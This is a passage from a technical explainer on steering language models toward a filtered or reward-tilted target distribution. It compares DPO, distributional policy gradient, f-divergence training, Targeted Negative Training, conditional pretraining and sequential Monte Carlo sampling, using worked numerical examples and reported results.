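P(annotator prefers y to y′) = σ(τ log(pθ(y | x) / p0(y | x)) − τ log(pθ(y′ | x) / p0(y′ | x)))

Training adjusts θ to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Before training, both logarithms are zero, so the formula predicts that annotators will prefer each output in any pair 50% of the time. At the target with τ = 1, the logarithms are 0.14 for A and −0.86 for C. Their difference is 1, the same as the difference in reward, so the formula predicts that annotators will prefer A to C 73% of the time.

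On models with up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO matched or outperformed it in summarisation and in replies to single questions. This supports Korbak and colleagues' emphasis on the target, because DPO keeps the target but discards the reinforcement learning. Reward still matters, since DPO learns from the comparisons that a reward model would have learned from.

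The loss constrains only the outputs that annotators compared, and only relative to each other. Suppose the dataset compares only A with C. A model that gives A a probability of 0.0575 and C a probability of 0.0080, a tenth of their values in the target, fits the comparisons just as well as the target does. The other 93% of its probability could go to D. A real model generalises from many comparisons and starts from p0, so such an extreme result is unlikely, but the loss doesn't rule it out. If annotators compared A and C only once and preferred A, the loss keeps falling as C's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of τ. The gap of 1 emerges only if annotators sometimes prefer C or disagree about similar pairs.

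### When the target itself lacks diversity

Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is partly meant to maintain diversity and prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that it does. The penalised objective has a single optimum, which gives a positive probability to every output the original model can produce.

A positive probability can still be negligible. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that the tilt multiplies the original odds between two outputs by exp(Δr/τ), where Δr is the reward gap. With τ = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(100), or more than 10⁴³. If both outputs were equally likely at first, the one with the slightly lower reward will in practice never be sampled.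 Perfect training with unlimited compute would give the same result, because the tilted distribution is the training target.

Lowering τ to suppress bad outputs can therefore make good ones less varied. Suppose a bad output scores 5 points below the best replies and the developer wants to cut its odds relative to them by a factor of a million. This requires τ ≈ 0.36. The same τ changes the relative odds of two good replies half a point apart by a factor of about 4, although the difference may be only noise in the reward model. The filter avoids this because it does not depend on reward gaps among acceptable outputs.

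If two answers have equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the original model for any τ. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a defect, because a correct but unusual answer never becomes more likely relative to a correct and common one. Whether it is a defect depends on the purpose. A developer who only wants to remove insults would like the other replies to keep their proportions, while a chemist looking for new molecules would not. In both cases, the target is no narrower than the acceptable part of the original model's distribution.

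When the rarer of two good outputs also has the higher reward, τ determines which one is more probable in the target. In one of their examples, the common output has a reward of 0.75 and an original log probability (natural log) of −4.05, while the rare one has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. They are equally probable in the target when τ = 0.25 / 1.90 ≈ 0.13. The common output is more probable when τ is larger than this, and the rare one when it is smaller.

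Reversing the penalty to τ·KL(p0‖pθ) doesn't guarantee diversity either. The optimum becomes τ·p0(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a formula for transforming the reward so that the two penalties have the same optimum, so choosing between them amounts to choosing how strongly rewards count. The difference can be large for undesirable outputs. In the four-output example with τ = 1, the reversed penalty reduces the probability of D from 1 in 100 to only about 1 in 590, compared with 1 in 12,900 under the usual tilt.

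GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer with a random choice of 1 or 2, each earning a reward of 1. With ordinary penalties, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to the objective, whatever the training algorithm. But the target for equal rewards preserves the original model's odds, so training must have missed the target at least in the runs that ended up giving only 2.

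Their remedy changes the rewards of all good outputs, meaning those above a chosen threshold. Each good output y gets the reward r(z) + τ(log p0(z) − log p0(y)), where z is the good output most probable under the original model. The extra term cancels the original probabilities, so all good outputs become equally probable in the target. In the four-output example with τ = 1 and a threshold of 1, A and B each get a probability of 0.467. In the test with answers 1 and 2, many runs then gave both about equally often.

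The gains on open-ended questions were smaller. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave. Ordinary reward training averaged 3.88, and the remedy averaged 4.14 with the usual penalty. That difference of 0.26 could easily be chance, since the standard error of each average is about 0.24. The remedy averaged 4.62 with the reversed penalty, which is a more convincing gain. A drawback of equalising the odds is that the original model's low probability for nonsense no longer counts against a nonsensical text if the reward model mistakenly scores it above the threshold.

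*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective, but specifically to the average reward. It argues that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that rare outcomes receive more reward. Training must treat this ratio as a fixed number at each step, because otherwise the probabilities cancel and the average is the same for every model.

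The trained model produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward, if no reward is negative. Up to a constant, the ratio is the forward-KL reward for a target proportional to r, so this method also amounts to matching a distribution. It suits tasks with a limited number of final answers. There are 10⁹⁴ possible texts of twenty tokens, and nonsense texts with tiny positive rewards could together easily outweigh all the good replies. A language model trained this way would therefore still need a penalty to keep it near the original model.

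## Training a model to match the target distribution

Training with a penalised reward reduces the reverse KL divergence between the model and the tilted target distribution. Reducing the forward KL divergence instead requires samples from the target, which a training program can't draw directly. Distributional policy gradient therefore draws samples from another distribution and weights them to approximate samples from the target. Other methods avoid these weights. Targeted Negative Training computes a target distribution for each token, and conditional training attaches quality labels to the training text.

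### Weighting samples from another distribution

If samples from the target were available, ordinary supervised training would be enough. The program would make each sample more probable, which lowers the forward KL because

KL(target‖pθ) = E[log target(y)] − E[log pθ(y)]

Both averages are over the target's samples, and only the second depends on the parameters θ. Distributional policy gradient rewrites the direction of training as an average over a proposal q, a distribution that is easy to sample:

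E_target[∇θ log pθ(y)] = E_q[(target(y) / q(y)) ∇θ log pθ(y)]

At each step, the program draws outputs from q and computes a weight for each one by dividing its target probability by its probability under q. It then raises the log-probability of each output in proportion to its weight. For a single prompt, the program can leave out the unknown constant Z, because dividing every weight by Z changes only the size of the step. With many prompts, it has to estimate Z for each one, or prompts with a large Z would count for more.

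In the four-output example with τ = 1 and the original model as the proposal, A and B each have a weight of about 1.15, C has 0.42, and D, the undesirable output, has 0.008. Ten thousand draws would contain about 5,000 A, 3,000 B, 1,900 C and 100 D. After weighting, these count as 5,747, 3,448, 803 and 0.8, which match the target's proportions.

If the target only filters out bad outputs, every acceptable output has the same weight and every bad one has a weight of zero, so the model is trained on the original model's outputs that pass the test. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that this common method, known as rejection sampling fine-tuning, is a special case of forward-KL training with a fixed proposal.

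### Why the weights become erratic

The weights always average 1 over the proposal, but when the proposal is far from the target, many weights can be near zero and a few very large. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues required every text to contain the word "amazing", which appeared in about one in 1,000 of the original model's texts. With that model as the proposal, texts containing the word have a weight of about 1,000 and all others have a weight of 0. About 77% of batches of 256 texts would contain no usable example, and most of the rest would push the model hard towards a single text.

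The filter's weights have variance 1/Z − 1. This is 999 in the "amazing" task but only about 0.01 in the four-output example, where 99% of outputs are acceptable. Erratic weights are therefore mainly a problem when acceptable texts are rare.

Rare failures are hard to remove by minimizing forward KL because they barely increase it. If a model produces bad outputs with probability ε and otherwise matches the filtered target distribution, its forward KL is −log(1 − ε). A failure rate of one in a million adds only about 0.000001, so forward KL gives rare failures as little weight as average reward does.

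Khalifa and colleagues reduce the noise by improving the proposal during training. They start with the original model as q and use the weighted samples to estimate the forward KL from the target to both q and the trained model. Whenever the trained model is closer, it replaces q. In the "amazing" task, a proposal that already uses the word in a tenth of its texts would give those texts weights of around 10 instead of 1,000. They found that training converged faster with these updates than with a fixed proposal.

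### Control without collapse

Generation with distributional control is Khalifa and colleagues' name for the whole procedure, from stating the requirements to training the model. They tested it on GPT-2 with 17 requirements that every text had to meet. For nine of these, the text had to contain a particular word, for four it had to contain any word from a topic list, and for four a classifier had to give it a particular label, such as "very positive". For comparison, they trained models with plain REINFORCE and with a penalised method that uses proximal policy optimization.

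REINFORCE quickly learned to meet the requirements but wrote repetitive text, such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". The penalised method met the requirements slightly more often than distributional control, but its texts were less varied and its training was much less stable. In the "very positive" task, two sentences made up 7,978 of the penalised model's 10,000 samples, and one of them, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", appeared 4,418 times. The examples printed for distributional control each appeared once.

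This collapse probably means that the penalised method missed its own target. With a pass-or-fail reward, that target keeps GPT-2's relative probabilities among the texts that pass, and one sentence is very unlikely to have made up 44% of GPT-2's positive texts. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well each algorithm approximates a target than of which target is better.

Distributional control also fell short of its target. After 30,000 steps, the average share of texts meeting the requirement was still rising but had not reached 100%. The shortfall was clearest when Khalifa and colleagues asked for biographies from a single profession, half of them about women:

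| Required profession | Share before | Share after | Women, after (goal 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The rarer the profession was at first, the further the model stayed from 100%. Forward KL helps explain why a quarter of the outputs could still fail in the science task. Training reduced the failing texts' contribution to the divergence from −log 0.012 ≈ 4.4 to −log 0.747 ≈ 0.29, a drop of more than 90%. For a requirement such as "never reveal private data", a model that failed 25% of the time would be useless, however small the remaining divergence.

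### Subtracting a baseline

Some of the noise arises because the weights are never negative. Suppose the trained model has already reached the target and also serves as the proposal, so every weight is 1. A batch that happens to contain only outputs A and B still makes both more probable at the expense of output C. These errors cancel over many batches, but each one moves the model away from the target.

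Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, borrowed the baseline from reinforcement learning to correct this. They subtract pθ(y) / q(y) from each weight, which gives

(target(y) − pθ(y)) / q(y)

Training now raises the probability of outputs the model produces too rarely and lowers the probability of those it produces too often. In the four-output example, D's weight at the start of training is now −0.99 instead of 0.008, so each sample of D directly lowers D's probability. When the model matches the target distribution, every weight is zero and training stops changing the model. The average direction of the updates is the same as before.

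The researchers trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on ten tasks, with and without the baseline. With the baseline, the model stayed closer to both the target distribution and the original model, and it met the requirements slightly more often. The baseline helped most with small batches. In the "amazing" task with batches of 256, training with the baseline needed one million samples before half the texts contained the word, while training without it never reached half. With the baseline and batches of 2,048, reaching half took four million samples.

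### Other measures of distance

Forward and reverse KL belong to a large family called f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities and are zero when the distributions are identical. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) derives one training rule for the whole family. The program samples from the trained model and gives each output a pseudo-reward that depends on the ratio target(y) / pθ(y). It then follows the REINFORCE gradient, treating the pseudo-reward as fixed during the step.

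Go and colleagues tested both KL divergences, total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of the two distributions' KL divergences from their half-and-half mixture. The table gives the pseudo-rewards at the start of training for the four-output example, plus an imaginary output that the target produces 1,000 times as often as the model. Every column except the one for total variation is shifted by a constant so that a ratio of 1 earns zero.

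| Output | Target / model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected good output | 1,000 | 999 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.42 | −0.58 | −0.86 | −0.34 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.008 | −0.99 | −4.86 | −0.69 | −0.5 |

Forward KL responds very strongly to good outputs to which the model gives too little probability. Reverse KL responds most strongly to outputs the model should avoid, because its pseudo-reward for a bad output falls without limit as the output's target probability approaches zero. The pseudo-rewards of the other three divergences never fall below −1, −0.69 and −0.5, so they hardly distinguish an output that should be 100 times rarer from one that should be a million times rarer.

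In a sentiment task, Go and colleagues used the logarithm of a classifier's probability as the reward and set τ to 0.1. The potential is then the probability raised to the tenth power, so a text rated 90% positive has 357 times the potential of one rated 50%. They trained models toward this target with each of the four measures. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive but least varied texts. It reached by far the lowest reverse KL but did not reduce the other three measures. Training with any of the other three reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

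Forward KL did surprisingly badly when Go and colleagues required rare words, the rarest of which appeared in about eight texts per million. Other measures beat it even when the final comparison used forward KL. They suspect that erratic pseudo-rewards are the cause. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still lagged. Total variation worked poorly when the original model was already close to the target, because it pushes each output just as hard whether the remaining error is large or tiny.

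Matching a target didn't always reduce quality. In a summarisation task, the researchers required the names in each summary to appear in the source article. Training made the summaries more consistent and brought them closer to human-written reference summaries, even though it never used those references. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far smaller than today's chatbots. The differences between the measures in the sentiment task did persist from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

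### Choosing between accuracy and coverage

Kruszewski and colleagues applied the same idea to a larger model, a theorem prover with seven billion parameters. They trained it to match the filter with a pseudo-reward that has an adjustable exponent:

(target(y) / pθ(y))^(1−α) − 1

With α = 0, this is the forward-KL pseudo-reward. With α = 0.999, a correct proof that the target produces 1,000 times as often as the model gets a reward of only 0.007. Nearly all correct proofs then get about 0 and all incorrect ones get −1, which is almost an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Intermediate values of α give extra reward to correct proofs that the model produces less often than the target does, but less than forward KL gives.

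The models were trained on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs automatically, with 200 held back for testing. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, was much more accurate than the original model on a single attempt, but the original model solved more theorems when each had 16 attempts per theorem. Training with α = 0.25 raised single-attempt accuracy less, but the resulting model solved the most theorems of all when allowed 256 attempts. For α of 0.995 or more, single-attempt accuracy matched that of the reinforcement learning methods, usually with better coverage.

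Training with GRPO or with α = 0.999 made many moderately difficult theorems easy for the model, but the trained models failed within 256 attempts on many of the hardest theorems that the original model had solved. With α = 0.25, fewer theorems became easy, but the model failed on only three that the original had solved. On one theorem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical.

Training was unstable for α of about 0.5 or less, so the researchers capped the pseudo-reward at 10. With α = 0.25, the cap applies whenever the target produces a proof more than about 24 times as often as the model does. A proof that the target produces 1,000 times as often therefore gets the same pseudo-reward as one it produces 25 times as often. The cap makes training more stable but loses some of the coverage that forward KL is supposed to provide.

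Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the measure of distance rather than the target. They leave open whether the measure affects the path of training or the best model that training can reach. When Go and colleagues used a pre-trained target model with the same architecture as the model being trained, so that an exact match was possible, reverse-KL training first reduced diversity and then restored it. This suggests that, at least for small models, reverse KL causes a lasting loss of diversity mainly when the model can't represent the target exactly.

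A theorem prover can try again after a failed proof, so it makes sense to accept some errors in exchange for coverage. That trade-off doesn't work for a chatbot that must avoid harmful replies, since the user sees the failure. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to a constraint could be more concerning when aligning a model's behaviour. Their experiments cover only Lean and one original model.

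### Removing marked tokens

All of these methods score complete texts and have to estimate the target from samples. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next token each time it runs. If someone marks the token where a text goes wrong, a program can calculate the desired probabilities at that position exactly.

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, define a target distribution for each token position. Where a token is marked as undesirable, they set its probability to zero and divide the other probabilities by their sum. For example, suppose the original model continues "You are an" with "idiot" at probability 0.10, "expert" at 0.60 and "optimist" at 0.30. If "idiot" is marked, its target probability is 0, and the targets for "expert" and "optimist" are 0.67 and 0.33. At unmarked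 positions, the target is the original model's own distribution. Training then lowers either the forward or the reverse KL divergence between the target and the trained model at each position.

Two older methods only lower the probability of marked tokens. Negative likelihood minimises the log-probability of a marked token, and unlikelihood maximises the log-probability that some other token appears. Neither specifies where the freed probability should go, so a model could satisfy both by moving all of it to a meaningless symbol.

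The token targets differ slightly from the filter over complete texts. Zhang and colleagues claim that a model matching every token target also matches the filter, but this holds only if a marked token is equally likely to appear later after every permitted token. In the earlier malaria example, removing the word where it appears leaves more mosquito openings than the filter does. In the simplest case, where the word can appear at only one position, the KL divergence from the original model is 1.20 for the token method and 0.69 for the filter. The gap shrinks when marked tokens are rare after every opening.

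The researchers tested the method on T5, a model with 220 million parameters, in two tasks: summarising news articles without inventing details and replying to online comments without insults. Automatic detectors flagged invented details and insults. The table compares unlikelihood with Targeted Negative Training after each method had removed at least 75% of the flagged outputs. It shows the best variant of Targeted Negative Training for replies and the only variant listed for summaries. The last two columns count obvious disfluencies.

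| Task and model | Flagged outputs | Identical to original output | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, original | 8.2% | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Replies, unlikelihood | 1.7% | 20% | 23 | 1,122 |
| Replies, targeted | 1.0% | 40% | 21 | 3 |
| Summaries, original | 21.3% | 100% | 76 | 0 |
| Summaries, unlikelihood | 3.4% | 8% | 127 | 324 |
| Summaries, targeted | 3.7% | 7% | 99 | 67 |

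For replies, Targeted Negative Training removed more insults, preserved twice as many outputs and added almost no disfluencies. For summaries, it was no better at preserving the original outputs, though it introduced fewer disfluencies.

Even in the better result, the model changed far more outputs than necessary. The researchers always chose the most probable token, so a model that matched the targets exactly would reproduce every original output that contained no marked token. It would leave about 92% of replies and 79% of summaries unchanged, but the trained model left only 40% and 7% unchanged. Most of the changes to acceptable outputs must therefore come from imperfect training.

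A test with PaLM 2, a one-billion-parameter model, showed a similar limit. Targeted Negative Training preserved the original summaries better than the older methods as long as it removed no more than half the hallucinations. Beyond that, the older methods preserved more but introduced many more obvious disfluencies. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing one marked word may make similar, unmarked bad words more common. A developer can mark those later and train again, since the order of removal doesn't affect the target.

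### Learning from labelled text

Conditional training teaches the model to distinguish good text from bad from the start. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence or line of code in the pre-training data. They put a "good" tag in front of those above a threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest. The model learned to predict the tags and text together by ordinary next-token prediction. To get acceptable text, the user starts the prompt with the good tag.

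A model that has learned the tagged text perfectly gives the Bayesian posterior after a good tag. Suppose the training data contained A, B, C and D in their original proportions, with good tags on A, B and C and a bad tag on D. The model would match the filter after a good tag and always produce D after a bad one. The program doesn't need to weight the examples or compute Z, because the tagged examples already come from the right distribution. The prior here is the distribution of the training text rather than an existing model.

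Conditional training also keeps information that data filtering discards. A model can learn grammar and facts from an offensive sentence while learning that such sentences follow the bad tag.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They sampled 4,096 texts from each model and averaged the probability a classifier gave that each text was toxic. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a reduction of 92%. Conditional training also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide, though filtering the data reduced style violations more. Like the small test sets discussed earlier, 4,096 samples give little information about the rarest outputs.

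To check fluency and general ability, the researchers measured KL(GPT-3‖model), a forward KL averaged over texts from the much larger GPT-3. This divergence rises when a model repeats itself or loses variety, but also when it avoids offensive text that GPT-3 sometimes writes. Among the methods that used the scores, conditional training had the best trade-off between toxicity and this divergence, and no method beat it on both measures in any of the three tasks. It also performed about as well as ordinary pre-training on standard benchmarks.

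Korbak's thesis suggests that some of the remaining divergence comes from the tags. GPT-3's texts contain no tags, so a model trained on text with a tag before each sentence assigns them lower probability. If so, the measurement exaggerates the loss of ability.

Korbak and colleagues also pre-trained a model in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it on tagged text for 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens. It remained more toxic than a model that had seen tags throughout training. They attribute this to the fine-tuned model having to unlearn behaviour that the other model never learned. However, if a developer already has a model, training a new one is usually far more expensive than fine-tuning.

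### What each method needs

The methods differ most in the information they require:

| Method | Needs | Aims to preserve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional policy gradient | A potential for complete texts and a proposal that produces acceptable ones | Relative odds of acceptable texts | Noisy when acceptable texts are rare, and some bad outputs remain |
| Targeted Negative Training | Marked tokens and a copy of the original model | Next-token probabilities apart from marked tokens | Misses unmarked faults, and large reductions change many good outputs |
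| Conditional training | A score for each sentence and, for the best results, a new pre-training run | What the model can learn from bad text | Works only through the tag, and a bad tag asks for bad text |

When a fault appears once in a million outputs, examples are hard to find for the first two methods, as they are for reward training. Targeted Negative Training also requires someone to mark any example that is found. Conditional training can use examples already in the training data. If sentences average 20 tokens, 3.32 billion tokens contain about 166 million sentences, so a fault in one sentence per million would appear about 166 times. Using existing examples helps only with faults that people have already written down, not those that arise when the model combines harmless material in a harmful way.

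None of these methods removes every bad output, so a developer may also need to check outputs while the model is in use. Khalifa and colleagues suggest correcting the remaining difference between the model and the target distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a new text and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the texts follow the target in the long run. They caution that this can be extremely slow and that it is hard to tell when it has run long enough.

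## Sampling from the target while text is being generated

A developer can also change how a program samples text from the model without changing the model's parameters. The simplest way is to generate complete texts and discard the bad ones. Other methods steer each text as it is generated, by estimating how likely the finished text is to be acceptable. All of these methods add computation to every reply, whereas training happens once.

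### Drawing again until a text passes

Rejection sampling, the method mentioned earlier, redraws until a text passes. It gives exact samples from the filtered distribution and takes an average of 1/Z draws per sample, where Z is the probability that a text passes. The program almost never has to redraw if one text in a million fails, but it needs an average of 435 draws per accepted text if only one in 435 passes, as in an experiment described below.

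With a graded potential such as φ = exp(r/τ), the program needs an upper limit M on φ, and it accepts a text y with probability φ(y)/M. In the four-output example with τ = 1, M is about 2.72. The program accepts each output as often as the imagined reviewer does, and it needs an average of M/Z = 2.72 / 2.365 ≈ 1.15 draws per accepted text. With a real reward model, M has to allow for the highest score any text could get. If ordinary replies score 3 and M allows for a score of 10, the program accepts an ordinary reply about once in 1,100 tries with τ = 1, or once in 1.2 million with τ = 0.5.

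Best-of-N sampling fixes the number of draws instead. The program generates N texts and returns the one with the highest reward, choosing at random if several are tied. In the four-output example this gives:

| Output | Reward | Original model | Tilt, τ = 1 | Best of 2 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.624 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.345 | 0.360 | 0.374 |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
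| D | −4 | 0.01 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

Best-of-2 gives results similar to the tilt here, but best-of-N uses only the ranking of the texts, while the tilt depends on the size of their rewards. Under best-of-N, D would be just as rare if its reward were −0.1. To approximate the tilt, the program can pick one of the N texts with probability proportional to its potential, which becomes accurate as N grows. With either method, the program checks a text only after writing all of it, so each failure uses up a complete generation.

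### Why blocking bad tokens gives the wrong distribution

As the malaria example showed, forbidding each token that would break the rule prevents bad texts but doesn't produce the same distribution of texts as the filter. To calculate the error in a smaller example, suppose the first token is X with probability 0.9 or Y with probability 0.1, and the text ends badly with probability 0.01 after X and 0.5 after Y.

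| First token | Original model | Chance of a good ending | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.947 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.053 |

The products add up to Z = 0.941, and dividing each by Z gives the target. A program that blocks only the bad ending does so after it has chosen the first token, so Y keeps its probability of 0.1, nearly twice its value under the target.

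In longer texts, early choices can lead to dead ends. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. With blocking, one continuation was "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The program allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, but the model then had no natural way to continue.

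Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, helps with dead ends, but it searches for the single most probable completion, which is often very short. In the same example, a wide search returned the one-word answer "no". The model gives this completion a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but each longer completion is even less likely because the remaining probability is divided among so many of them.

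Weights can correct the distribution that blocking produces. At each step, the program multiplies a text's weight by the total probability of the tokens it still allows, which is 0.99 after X and 0.5 after Y. Of 1,000 texts written with blocking, about 900 begin with X and 100 with Y. After weighting, they count as about 891 and 50, which matches the target's proportions. In long texts, however, the repeated multiplication can leave a few texts with most of the total weight.

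### The optimal twist

It would be better to choose the first token with the right probability from the start. For that, the program needs the values 0.99 and 0.5 before it chooses. These are the values of the optimal twist function ψ*, which gives each opening, or partial text, the average potential of its completions:

ψ*(opening) = Σ p0(rest | opening) φ(whole text)

The sum runs over every way of finishing the text. For a filter, ψ* is the chance that the original model will finish acceptably.

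To see why these values are the right ones, add up the target probabilities of all texts that share an opening:

target(opening) = Σ p0(opening) p0(rest | opening) φ(whole text) / Z

= p0(opening) ψ*(opening) / Z

Dividing this expression for an opening with one more token by the expression for the opening itself gives the probability of the next token:

target(token | opening) = p0(token | opening) × ψ*(opening + token) / ψ*(opening)

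Before the first token, ψ* equals Z, the average potential of all texts, so the probability of Y is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.941 ≈ 0.053. After Y, the good ending has a twist of 1 and a probability of 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1, while the bad ending has a twist of 0 and a probability of 0. With the optimal twists, a program could generate exact samples from the target one token at a time, without discarding any.

Computing these twists exactly is as hard as computing Z. To estimate them, it helps that the twist of an opening is the average of the twists one token later, weighted by the original model's probabilities. In this example, 0.941 = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5.

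### Growing several texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) grows several partial texts in parallel and uses weights to decide which ones to continue. In a paper that preceded their work on RePULSe, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, combined it with learned estimates of the twists. The program works as follows:

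1. Start K texts from the same prompt.
2. Draw the next token of each text from a proposal q, such as the original model.
3. Give each text the weight

   w = [p0(token | opening) / q(token | opening)] × [ψ(opening + token) / ψ(opening)]

At the last token, the true potential φ(whole text) replaces ψ(opening + token).
4. If the texts are unfinished, draw K texts from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. This tends to copy texts with high weights and drop those with low ones. Then return to step 2.
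5. Once the texts are complete, return one of them with probability proportional to its weight from the last step.

With K = 1,000 in the two-token example, the original model as the proposal and the optimal twists, about 900 texts begin with X and 100 with Y. The weights of an X text and a Y text are in the ratio 0.99 to 0.5, so after step 4 about 947 texts begin with X and 53 with Y. Then 1% of the X texts and half of the Y texts end badly and get a weight of 0. Each remaining X text has a weight of 1 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01 and each remaining Y text has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the total weights are still about 947 and 53.

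The final weights also correct errors in the twists. If the estimate for Y were 0.9 instead of 0.5, about 92 texts would begin with Y after the first round. Half of them would end well, each with a weight of 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11. Their total weight would be 51, against 908 for the X texts, so Y's share would again be 51 / 959 ≈ 5.3%. But when K is small, a twist that is far too low can eliminate every text with an unusual but good opening, and later weights can't bring those texts back.

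If the program starts with a twist of 1 for the empty text, the product of each step's average weight estimates Z. The estimate is correct on average even when the twists are poor, so SMC is useful for measuring how rare an output is as well as for producing it.

A program wastes fewer texts if its proposal includes the twists, so that q is proportional to p0·ψ. At every token except the last, a text's weight then depends on the tokens before it, not on the one the program draws. With the optimal twists all the weights would be equal, and a single text would be enough. This proposal needs a twist for every possible next token, so Zhao and colleagues designed the twist network to make that calculation practical.

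Repeated copying can leave the surviving texts with nearly identical openings. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, criticise SMC for this loss of diversity and for the large number of texts it may need. Lew and colleagues reduce the loss of diversity by resampling without replacement. They also store the model's calculations for shared openings to avoid repeating them. Another way to preserve diversity is to skip step 4 while the weights are still fairly even.

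### Learning the twists

Developers can estimate the twists with a classifier, as in Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* (2021). They have the original model finish partial texts, check the results, and train the classifier to predict from the partial text alone whether the finished text passed. Half of the completions of Y pass, so the best prediction for Y is 0.5, which is the optimal twist. If one outcome is extremely rare, nearly all the training examples have the same label, so the classifier has little to learn from.

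Soft Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, uses the averaging rule instead. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithm of an opening's twist and the logarithm of the average twist one token later. At the end of the text, it compares the estimate with the true potential. If the current estimates were 0.99 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.8 for the empty text, training would move the 0.8 towards 0.941. The program doesn't need several completions of the same opening, but errors in later twists can spread to earlier ones. A strict filter's potential also has to be softened, because it can be zero and the logarithm of zero is infinite.

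Zhao and colleagues introduced contrastive twist learning, which compares openings from the target with openings from the distribution that the current twists imply, p0·ψ rescaled to sum to one. For each length of opening, training follows the direction

E_target[∇ log ψ(opening)] − E_current[∇ log ψ(opening)]

This raises the twist of openings that are too rare under the current twists and lowers the twist of those that are too common. Suppose X and Y both start with a twist of 1. Y then makes up 10% of the current distribution but 5.3% of the target, so its twist falls and X's rises. Training stops changing them when their ratio is 0.99 to 0.5. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying both twists by the same constant does not change the rescaled distribution.

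The contrastive update minimises the forward KL at each length. The researchers chose this direction hoping that early errors wouldn't make SMC drop openings that could still lead to good results. When exact target samples are unavailable, they weight complete texts by the true potential and truncate them to each length. RePULSe uses a related form that trains the proposal directly.

They compared the methods on two tasks whose targets allow exact sampling, so that they could measure KL in both directions. In one, GPT-2 Medium wrote one-star reviews beginning "I bought this". In the other, a small story model had to write 15 tokens that fitted a given ending of 10 tokens. For comparison, they also trained proposals without twists, using distributional policy gradient and proximal policy optimization. Another twist method, SIXO, trains a classifier to distinguish openings from the target and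 openings from the original model. Lower values are better:

| Method | Reviews, forward KL | Reviews, reverse KL | Fitting an ending, forward KL | Fitting an ending, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.47 | 0.55 | 8.87 | 23.93 |
| SIXO | 0.59 | 0.73 | 7.43 | 20.34 |
| Soft Q-learning | 0.81 | 0.94 | 14.96 | 31.35 |
| FUDGE | 0.77 | 1.01 | 19.85 | 60.93 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 0.57 | 0.72 | 4.90 | 13.27 |
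| Proximal policy optimization | 0.87 | 1.04 | 14.07 | 19.37 |

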